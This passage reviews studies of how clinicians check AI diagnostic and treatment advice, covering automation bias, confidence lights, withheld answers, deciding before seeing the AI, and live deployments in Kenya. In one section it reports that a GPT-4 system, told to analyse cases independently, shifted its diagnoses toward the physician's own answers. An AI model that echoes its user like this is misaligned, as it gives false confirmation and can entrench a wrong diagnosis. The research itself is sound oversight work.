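The quality of the explanation hardly affected whether the radiologists followed a diagnosis. In the step-by-step group, they followed 94% of correct diagnoses with a faulty explanation and 91% of those with a sound one. All the wrong diagnoses in this group had faulty explanations, and the radiologists rejected most of them. They seem to have judged the diagnosis against the image and paid less attention to the explanation. The result may not apply to cases without an image.

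The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because physicians normally work with a list of possible diagnoses. The paper suggests that five named options look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists may have given too much weight to the ranking. The cases with wrong answers also differed partly between groups, and some wrong answers may have been more tempting than others.

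### Traffic lights in Lahore

The second Lahore trial tested a signal that is simpler to use than an explanation. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the cases. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light. The control group saw the advice without these signals.

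In their registered plan, Qazi and colleagues describe asking three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in each recommendation. The average rating determined the colour of the light. It was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy was 90% and the models gave ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the light would be red.

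Physicians in the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is about half the 14.0 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the first Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, although that trial used an older model. Given the wide interval, the true effect could be too small to matter much in practice or large enough to undo most of such a loss.

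As in the first trial, the score covers a physician's whole answer, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught flawed advice. If all of the benefit came from the three cases with flawed advice, physicians' scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. But the signals could also have improved answers on the other three, for instance by giving physicians more confidence in sound advice.

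The treatment group saw both the lights and the accuracy figure, so the study can't separate their effects. The lights are the more likely cause, since they could differ between flawed and sound advice. But the average accuracy figure may have made the physicians more careful with every case, which would have helped because half of the advice was flawed.

Planted errors may also make this kind of signal look better than it would in everyday use. When researchers alter a recommendation, the three models are rating a mistake made by someone else, which they might easily detect. In a clinic, the mistake would come from ChatGPT, so GPT-5.1 would be rating output from the same model, and the other two might miss some of the same errors. All three could then give a wrong answer a high confidence rating, and the light would turn orange or even green.

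### Pharmacists and the histogram

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, studied how pharmacists check filled prescriptions. Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist compares the pills in the bottle with a picture of the right drug. Thirty US pharmacists did this on a computer for 200 bottles, 100 with AI advice and 100 without.

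The researchers randomised 15 of the pharmacists to "black-box" advice, which showed only whether the pills matched the picture in features such as colour, shape and imprint. The other 15 saw the same advice and a histogram of the probabilities that the AI assigned to different drugs. The software produced the histogram by running its model 50 times on each photograph, with slight random changes to the network. Agreement among the 50 predictions indicated fairly high certainty, while a spread over several drugs indicated uncertainty.

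The AI normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. The researchers chose images that lowered this to 79%, so that each pharmacist would see enough errors.

| Pharmacists' correct decisions | No AI | Black-box advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug in the bottle, AI advised rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug in the bottle, AI advised accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
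| Right drug in the bottle, AI advised accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug in the bottle, AI advised rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The figures without AI cover all the bottles with wrong drugs or right drugs, so they appear twice. They also come from a different set of images, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

The second row matters most for patients, because a pharmacist who accepts the AI's mistake in these cases hands over the wrong drug. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles of this kind, so the percentages correspond to 25 of 30 correct decisions with the histogram and 23 of 30 without it. That difference of two decisions is far too small to support Lester and colleagues' description of the histogram as a safeguard against such mistakes.

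The other rows are based on many more decisions. With the histogram, pharmacists rejected more bottles containing the wrong drug, but they also rejected more containing the right one, even when the AI had correctly advised accepting it. Lester and colleagues think the histogram made pharmacists more cautious by reminding them that the AI could be wrong.

The overall figures fit that explanation. Pharmacists with the histogram rejected about 95% of the wrong drugs and accepted 92% of the right ones, while those with black-box advice rejected about 91% and accepted 95%. The two groups were almost equally good at telling right bottles from wrong ones (d′ of about 3.1 and 3.0, respectively). The histogram mainly changed how readily pharmacists rejected a bottle, as a general warning might have done. It may also have done more, because pharmacists with the histogram more often overruled the AI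 when it wrongly advised rejecting the right drug.

The extra caution would lead to more needless rejections per error caught in a real pharmacy, where wrong drugs are much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 bottles contain the wrong drug and that the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the table, pharmacists with the histogram would catch about 0.6 more of the wrong bottles than those with black-box advice, but would reject about 50 more of the right ones, or roughly 80 for each additional error caught. This may be worthwhile if a rejection means only a second look, since the wrong drug can kill. It would be less worthwhile if staff had to refill the bottle each time.

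The pharmacists decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster with the histogram than with black-box advice, depending on the type of case. So warnings about uncertainty don't necessarily make checks slower, at least when the evidence is a photograph shown next to the advice.

### What happens when the AI withholds its answer

Selective prediction withholds suspect AI answers instead of flagging them, so the wrong ones it withholds can't mislead reviewers. Developers usually estimate the benefit by combining the AI's results on the cases it answers with clinicians' unaided results on the rest. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld an answer behave as they would without AI.

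*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. The task was again to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure, and the AI gave scores from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomised 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, they replaced the scores likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you".

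The results below cover only those misleading scores, about 90% of which were wrong.

| | Clinician alone | All scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
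| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to the level of clinicians working alone, but the mix of errors changed. Clinicians wrongly diagnosed fewer conditions than they did without AI and missed more of those that were present. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, which was statistically significant.

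The comparison with the middle column is more troubling, because hiding a misleading score seems to have helped only patients who did not have the condition. When a patient had the condition, a misleading score usually indicated that it was unlikely. Clinicians failed to treat 41% of these conditions when they saw the score and 42% when it was hidden.

Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though everyone in the group had to confirm before going on that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily and drew attention away from the one without a score. Both explanations are worrying for ordinary practice, because the survey made clinicians rate all three conditions separately for every patient, and on a ward nobody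 would make them consider the condition with no score.

Previous experience with decision support software may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used it and by only 2 points among those who had. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

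The benefit is uncertain. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them. The paper also tested each AI group only against unaided performance, although the randomised comparison was between the two AI groups. The five-point difference in treatment accuracy between those groups may be partly chance.

The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. Real software doesn't have these and must rely on its estimated confidence, so it would show some wrong answers with high estimated confidence and hide some right ones. Hiding right answers also deprives clinicians of useful help. On the conditions that the AI mostly got right, clinicians chose the correct treatment 76% of the time alone and 81% to 83% of the time when they saw the scores.

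### Which warnings are worth their cost?

Signals about the individual case have the best support, but it comes mainly from the second Lahore trial, and one trial with 72 physicians and planted errors is weak evidence for buying a system. None of these experiments tested a disclaimer or an average accuracy figure on its own. Step-by-step explanations may be worth showing because they seem to help physicians accept good advice. Neither these explanations nor heatmaps have clearly helped anyone reject bad advice, so a hospital should not count an explanation as a safety measure.

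Whether to flag an AI answer or withhold it depends on which error is worse. Withholding makes sense when the main danger is treating people who are not ill, but it is a poor choice for respiratory failure, where Jabbour and colleagues argue that leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily. When the reviewer's task is to reject faulty items, a cautionary signal like the pharmacists' histogram tends to have the opposite effect, because doubt leads to more rejections.

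Before adding flags to an AI system, a hospital could run the system on stored records of past cases with known answers and count how many of its errors get flagged. That step needs no clinicians. The hospital would also need to measure how often clinicians who see flags catch the unflagged errors, compared with a group working without flags. If they catch fewer, that could cancel the benefit of the flags.

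## Does it help if the clinician decides before seeing the AI's answer?

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before thinking about the case may never form the independent view needed to check it. Asking the doctor to decide first should prevent this, but it might also make them stick with their own wrong diagnosis when the AI is right.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | First | Then | Finally |
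|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI analyses the case | The clinician sees the case and the AI's answer together | The clinician decides |
| Clinician first | The clinician records a provisional answer | The AI's answer appears | The clinician keeps or revises the answer |
| AI as critic | The clinician writes a diagnosis or plan | The AI lists problems with it | The clinician keeps or revises the plan |
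| Later approval | The AI questions the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan | The clinician reviews the draft without having met the patient | The clinician approves it, edits it or contacts the patient |

Suppose a patient with chest pain and breathlessness has a blood clot in the lung, but the doctor would diagnose pneumonia. If the AI goes first and suggests a clot, the doctor is unlikely to overlook it. Showing the AI's answer first should therefore reduce errors where the clinician never thinks of the right answer. It adds little time and may save some. But if the AI also suggests pneumonia, the doctor has no reason to look further, and another doctor who would have thought of the clot unaided may miss it.

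Deciding first should reduce that second kind of error. A doctor who has already written "blood clot" will notice that the AI disagrees, and a radiologist who has searched the whole image before seeing any marks is less likely to skip the unmarked parts. However, recording a provisional answer and then returning to the case takes extra time.

An AI critic comments on the clinician's plan instead of offering its own. An early example is ATTENDING, a 1983 program that critiqued a physician's management plan. A drug-interaction alert is also a simple critic, since it responds to an order the prescriber has already made. A critic should catch slips and gaps in the plan. The more objections it raises, including unfounded ones, the more time the clinician spends reading them. The main danger is that the clinician may take a lack of objections as approval.

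Later approval can save the most time because the clinician doesn't interview the patient. It should also reduce errors from missed questions if the AI interviews the patient more thoroughly than a busy doctor would. The clinician's review should stop unsafe advice from reaching the patient. However, the clinician starts from a finished draft and can't easily tell what the AI failed to ask.

### First opinion or second opinion

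Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the first two arrangements. They randomised 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to use a custom GPT-4 system for either a first or a second opinion. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

Physicians in the first-opinion group pasted the case into the system and could use its answer from the start. Those in the second-opinion group first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's analysis, and decided whether to revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised each one. Because both groups had access to this critique, the trial can't show its separate effect.

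Other physicians scored the answers without knowing where they came from. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's summary) |

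Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result, but it doesn't support the idea that physicians should decide first.

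The 75% comes from the answers the second-opinion group gave before using the AI. Some of that group's improvement may therefore have come from looking at the case again, which can help even without new advice.

Physicians in the second-opinion group answered each case before and after seeing the AI's answer. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth up to four points per case, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13. Some scores may have fallen because the physician misapplied sound advice, so the falls don't measure how often physicians accepted the AI's errors.

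The trial provides little evidence about how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, because an AI that scores nearly 90% gives wrong advice too rarely for deciding first to offer much protection. A trial with a weaker AI, or one with planted errors, would test that protection better.

Deciding first added little time. Physicians assigned to decide before seeing the AI's answer took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those assigned to see it first, and the difference was not statistically significant. Six of the 43 physicians assigned to decide first did not always do so. Some, for example, pasted the case into the AI without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded these six, the difference grew from 57 to 92 seconds and became significant. Physicians in a busy clinic would have more reason to skip deciding first.

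### The AI's answer moved towards the clinician's

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Everett and colleagues instructed the system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. They then sampled 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had proposed.

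The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not received the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. Complete overlap in recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%. The change in the diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the samples are small and the researchers planned this analysis after the trial.

The system listed five diagnoses, so if it repeated the physician's three, it had room for only two others. In the earlier example, a doctor who typed in "pneumonia" would be more likely to see pneumonia in the AI's answer. The doctor might take this as confirmation and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

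Software could avoid this by running the AI on the case alone, storing the result and showing it only after the clinician has answered. An AI that critiques the clinician's plan can't work this way, because it needs the plan as input. It could still produce its own diagnosis first and then compare the plan with it.

### Deciding first when reading X-rays

*Who Goes First?*, by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), measured how deciding before seeing the AI's advice affects responses to it, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's predictions with the image. The other eight made provisional decisions first, then saw the predictions and could revise their decisions.

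The table covers the findings on which experts are least likely to disagree, where the correct answers are most reliable. Each finding was either present or absent, so a radiologist who was right when the AI was wrong had rejected its advice. The last row is an estimate that assumes the AI is wrong on 60 of every 1,000 findings, which was its overall error rate in the study.

| | AI first | Radiologist first |
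|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 62% | 66% |
| Rejected correct advice | 4% | 6% |
| Final errors per 1,000 findings (estimate) | About 60 | About 77 |

Deciding first raised the share of wrong advice that radiologists caught by four percentage points, but it also made them reject more correct advice. Because most of the advice was correct, this harm outweighed the benefit. At these rates, deciding first would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong about more than a third of findings. That threshold is very uncertain because the differences are small and only 19 people took part.

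The error total also combines missed findings with false alarms. When the AI was right, radiologists who decided first missed 8% of the findings that were present, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who decided first made more errors overall because they more often reported findings that were absent. Deciding first could still be the better choice if missing a disease is much worse than raising a false alarm, although these differences may be due to chance.

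The order hardly mattered for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed with it in 67% of decisions in the group that saw its answer first and 65% in the group that gave a provisional answer first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. If so, requiring a provisional answer would help little with the decisions that hospitals worry about most.

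Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds reading each image. But radiologists who decided first called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and felt more strongly that it slowed them down. They also said they were less willing to use such a tool at work. With so few participants, these differences in opinion are only suggestive.

### Evidence from people choosing food

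Much of the case for making people decide first comes from research outside medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 people recruited online, not clinicians. They looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes.

The experiment compared two ordinary displays with three designs meant to make people think. The ordinary displays showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Of the other three, one required a decision before the suggestion appeared, one showed the suggestion only if the person clicked a button, and one made everybody wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but people still made some errors they would have avoided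 without the AI.

The combined result doesn't show how much deciding first helped, because a delay or a button may have helped just as much. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people liked the most effective designs least, and that the designs gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work. Clinicians know far more about their task than these participants did, but they may also dislike extra steps.

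### Does committing to an answer make clinicians reject good advice?

Fogliato's study of radiologists gives the most direct support for this objection. Those who decided before seeing the AI's predictions later revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. Their final answers matched the AI's on 89% of findings and were right on 90%, while the AI was right on 94%. These figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists left many of their own errors uncorrected.

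Physicians in other studies changed their minds more readily. In Everett's study, the second-opinion group had room to improve in about 86 cases, and their scores rose in 52 of them (60%). The system may have helped by showing each disagreement and requiring physicians to make an explicit choice. The radiologists in Fogliato's study, by contrast, had already gone through 33 findings per image, and many spent little time on the AI's predictions.

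In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) ran an online survey of 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. The doctors judged 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung). For each X-ray, they first said whether they suspected a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's marks on the same image and said whether they would order a CT scan.

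Five of the X-rays showed a subtle pneumothorax, and doctors recognised these only 55% of the time. They answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the AI correctly marked the air, they chose a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%) but not in the other 128.

That 38% probably overstates how often doctors rejected the AI's finding. A doctor who accepted the mark might have seen no need for a CT scan, and the answer options gave doctors no clear way to say that the AI had prompted one. In about 30% of all pairs of answers, the two answers contradicted each other. When Cırıl and colleagues excluded these pairs, the overall rise in CT orders shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 5.1. The study also can't show whether doctors catch the AI's errors, because the researchers deliberately used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly.

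Goddard's general practitioners also committed to a prescription before seeing advice, and their results give a rough estimate of how often they ignored correct advice and followed wrong advice. If they started out wrong in about half of the 364 cases with correct advice, as they did overall, they corrected 68 of about 180 wrong prescriptions and left some 60% unchanged. In the cases with wrong advice, they gave up roughly a third of their right prescriptions. Committing first therefore didn't prevent either mistake. The Milan mammography experiment also found only a small difference in how often radiologists followed altered advice when they decided before seeing it rather than after.

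Neither the study of emergency doctors nor the study of general practitioners had a group that saw the advice first, so their high rates of rejected good advice don't prove that deciding first caused the rejections. Fogliato's comparison did have such a group, and found that clinicians who decided first rejected correct advice only two percentage points more often. The objection therefore seems right that deciding first leads clinicians to reject more good advice, but the best available measurement suggests that the effect is small for each suggestion. It still matters with an accurate AI because nearly all suggestions are then correct.

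The evidence gives little reason to require clinicians to give a provisional answer for every case. The requirement makes more sense when an AI is new to a hospital or often wrong, or when clinicians are much better than the AI at a particular task. It also gives the hospital a record of what clinicians would have decided alone, which it needs to measure how often they change a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's. With selective prediction, the system withholds doubtful answers, so clinicians make an unaided decision only on those cases, but they may misinterpret the missing answer.

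### Approving a case that the AI has worked up

Google's AMIE is an experimental AI system that interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a modified version gathered the patient's history but was not supposed to give personal diagnosis or treatment advice. A second component checked each reply for such advice before the patient saw it. After the interview, the system wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

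An experienced primary care physician later reviewed the case. The screen showed the full conversation beside the note and the draft message. The physician could edit the note and message, and either approved the message for sending or asked for a follow-up consultation.

The study used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview. Independent physicians later rated the results.

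Overseeing physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing an AMIE case than primary care physicians had spent on a complete text consultation in an earlier study. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different physicians. Typing is also slower than talking, so the time saved over an ordinary visit could be much smaller. In interviews afterwards, the overseeing physicians said editing the notes was mentally demanding, often because they felt the notes had to suit the patient, other clinicians and billing. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the length of AMIE's notes added to the effort.

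After review, the leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, according to an automated rating, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE also covered more of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, but left out about 36% of them. An overseeing physician who reads only the note may not notice that a question was never asked.

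The review itself added little to the diagnosis. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. When early-career physicians had done the work-up instead of AMIE, edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60.

This contrast may arise partly because AMIE's diagnoses started out better, which left more room for edits to make them worse. The raters may also have disagreed with the overseeing physicians about what made a good answer. The physicians had no training in this kind of review and could not question the patient themselves before deciding. Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Google's parent company, think training and a more flexible system would improve the results.

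The physicians accepted AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but the raters judged that the physicians had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. This suggests that physicians often left problems in place or introduced new ones, so the 43.3% figure does not measure missed errors alone.

Reviewers seem to have done better with factual mistakes. In one case, AMIE's note omitted the patient's upper right abdominal pain and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can find such an error by comparing the note with the conversation, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseeing physicians consistently corrected invented details. Judging whether the diagnosis follows from the facts takes more work, and a physician can't do it by checking a single line of the conversation.

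When a physician approves AMIE's work later, the screen could show the conversation first and reveal AMIE's diagnosis only after the physician has recorded one. The physician would then have an independent view to compare with the draft, but later approval would save less time. Physicians in the AMIE study saw everything together, so we can't tell from it whether the independent view would be worth the extra time.

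## Does checking hold up in everyday clinical work?

The physicians who approved AMIE's work reviewed conversations with actors, and most of the other experiments also used prepared cases with no patient waiting. Clinicians could catch more or fewer AI errors on a real ward, because simulated cases leave out some things that make checking harder and others that make it easier.

### What a simulated case leaves out

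The most obvious difference is time. The physicians in the first Lahore trial had more than 12 minutes to diagnose each written case. In the Kenyan clinics described below, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and in that time the clinician had to question and examine the patient, write the record and prescribe. According to an article in BMJ Future Health (2026), keeping a "clinician in the loop" gives the job of overseeing AI to people whose time and attention are already at their limits.

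Participants in an experiment can also usually finish a case without interruption. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, in the Substack newsletter rationals, reports that a healthy man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI summary in his record wrongly said he had type 2 diabetes and probable angina, although he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. According to the NHS, a staff member who prepared such summaries had spotted problems in the draft, but was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. In most experiments, this person would have counted as catching the error.

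The same case shows why everyday care can also be safer than an experiment. A nurse questioned the entry at the man's next blood test, and together they found the mistake. Patients, nurses and pharmacists all get chances to notice what the first reviewer missed. A doctor who has just examined a patient also knows more than any written case contains, and may see at once that a summary mentions a symptom the patient never had. Clinicians are probably also more careful when they could harm someone, but an experiment without patients can't show how much more.

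The AI is also wrong far more often in most experiments than in any system that a hospital would be likely to buy.

### Vigilance and rare errors

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in a *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, that hospitals should not rely on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe. They propose designing systems so that human vigilance works better. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality research, calls the gradual loss of watchfulness that can occur when an AI seldom makes mistakes "vigilance decrement".

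A rough calculation suggests that reviewers would get little practice at catching errors. If a clinician reviews 20 AI suggestions a day and one in 200 is wrong, they would see one error every 10 working days on average. If they catch 40% of errors, they would notice one every 25 working days, or about one a month, and checking would seem to produce nothing on the other days.

Laboratory research on visual search supports the argument. When people look for a target among other objects, they miss a larger share of targets if few displays contain one, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there. This finding applies well to a radiologist searching unmarked mammograms, but less well to a doctor reading an AI's treatment plan, who has no fixed target to search for and may recognise a dangerous dose even if such doses are rare.

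Errors can also be common in practice. A long document can contain a mistake even if nearly every sentence is right. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, an AI system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. The physicians may have missed some problems, so the true rates could be higher.

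### AI drafts of messages to patients

Some health systems use LLMs to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test how well physicians check these drafts, as summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before sending the replies.

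The physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average implies about 53 misses in total, and 13 per draft already makes 52, so the four errors must have been about equally hard to notice. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity can't explain the misses. Physicians may have missed the errors because they trusted the drafts, which 90% agreed were trustworthy. However, every message came with a draft, so the study can't show how many of the same omissions physicians would have made when writing their own replies.

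Clinicians seem less willing to accept AI-drafted replies to patients in live use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found a utilisation rate of 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that adoption was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues studied 10,679 replies and found that physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*.

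Low use protects patients from some unnoticed errors, because an unused draft can't mislead them. But these studies did not count the errors in the drafts that clinicians sent. Clinicians may also have ignored drafts because of their tone or length, in which case the drafts they used would be no more accurate than the ones they discarded.

### Discharge summaries for real patients

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an October 2026 preprint, counted the errors that remained after clinicians reviewed AI drafts. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to discharge documents that clinicians assembled from standard templates or that an LLM drafted. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. The LLM made the errors itself, rather than researchers planting them, and clinicians reviewed the drafts as part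 of real care.

| Type of error in the AI drafts | Number | Removed by clinicians | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Both types | 44 | 24 | 55% |

The numbers are small, but the gap between the two types of error is unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who has just treated a child can recognise an invented symptom. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it replaces something that was in the notes. For example, "RA" can mean "room air" or "rheumatoid arthritis". A doctor who wrote "oxygen 98% RA" may skim past the wrong expansion because the measurement is familiar.

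Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left in 20 of the 44 errors, so a hospital that counted edits would overestimate how carefully they reviewed the documents. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as serious, and families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the others. The trial included only 58 AI drafts from one department, so it could easily have missed a rare but dangerous error.

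### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

The largest live studies of LLM advice come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review a patient's record while the clinician fills it in. Each time the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis, the tool returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

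Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half, the tool ran in the background without showing its output, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

Clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. Raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these rates are less reliable than the difference between the groups. Raters also saw only the records, so a tool that prompts clinicians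 to write down more could improve the records more than it improves care.

At first, clinicians paid little attention to the alerts. Korom and colleagues found that in the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red response, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

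Some early problems at Penda would never arise in a vignette study. Penda first considered running the model only when a patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. These clinicians had to change how they worked before checking could make any difference.

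The ranking was an imperfect measure of checking because it rewarded clinicians for complying with the AI's advice. A clinician who rightly ignored a mistaken red alert would have looked worse. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so greater compliance probably helped patients overall, but it doesn't show that clinicians became better at telling good advice from bad.

The raters' findings also show that when the tool gave no warning, this did not reliably mean that nothing was wrong. The table includes visits with clinicians who could not see the colours.

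| Final response on this part of the record | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours were informative. But the raters found a diagnostic error in one in five visits that ended in green. The study did not test whether a green tick made clinicians less careful, which was the danger in Lyell's prescribing experiment. The software also ran unseen in the other group, so researchers could compare how the two groups treated patients after a first green response.

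OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later (3.8% were not feeling better with the tool and 4.3% without it). About 60% of patients had no outcome data.

### A larger test of patient outcomes

A later trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, looked for effects on patients. Funded by the Gates Foundation, it randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool nearly identical to the earlier one between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

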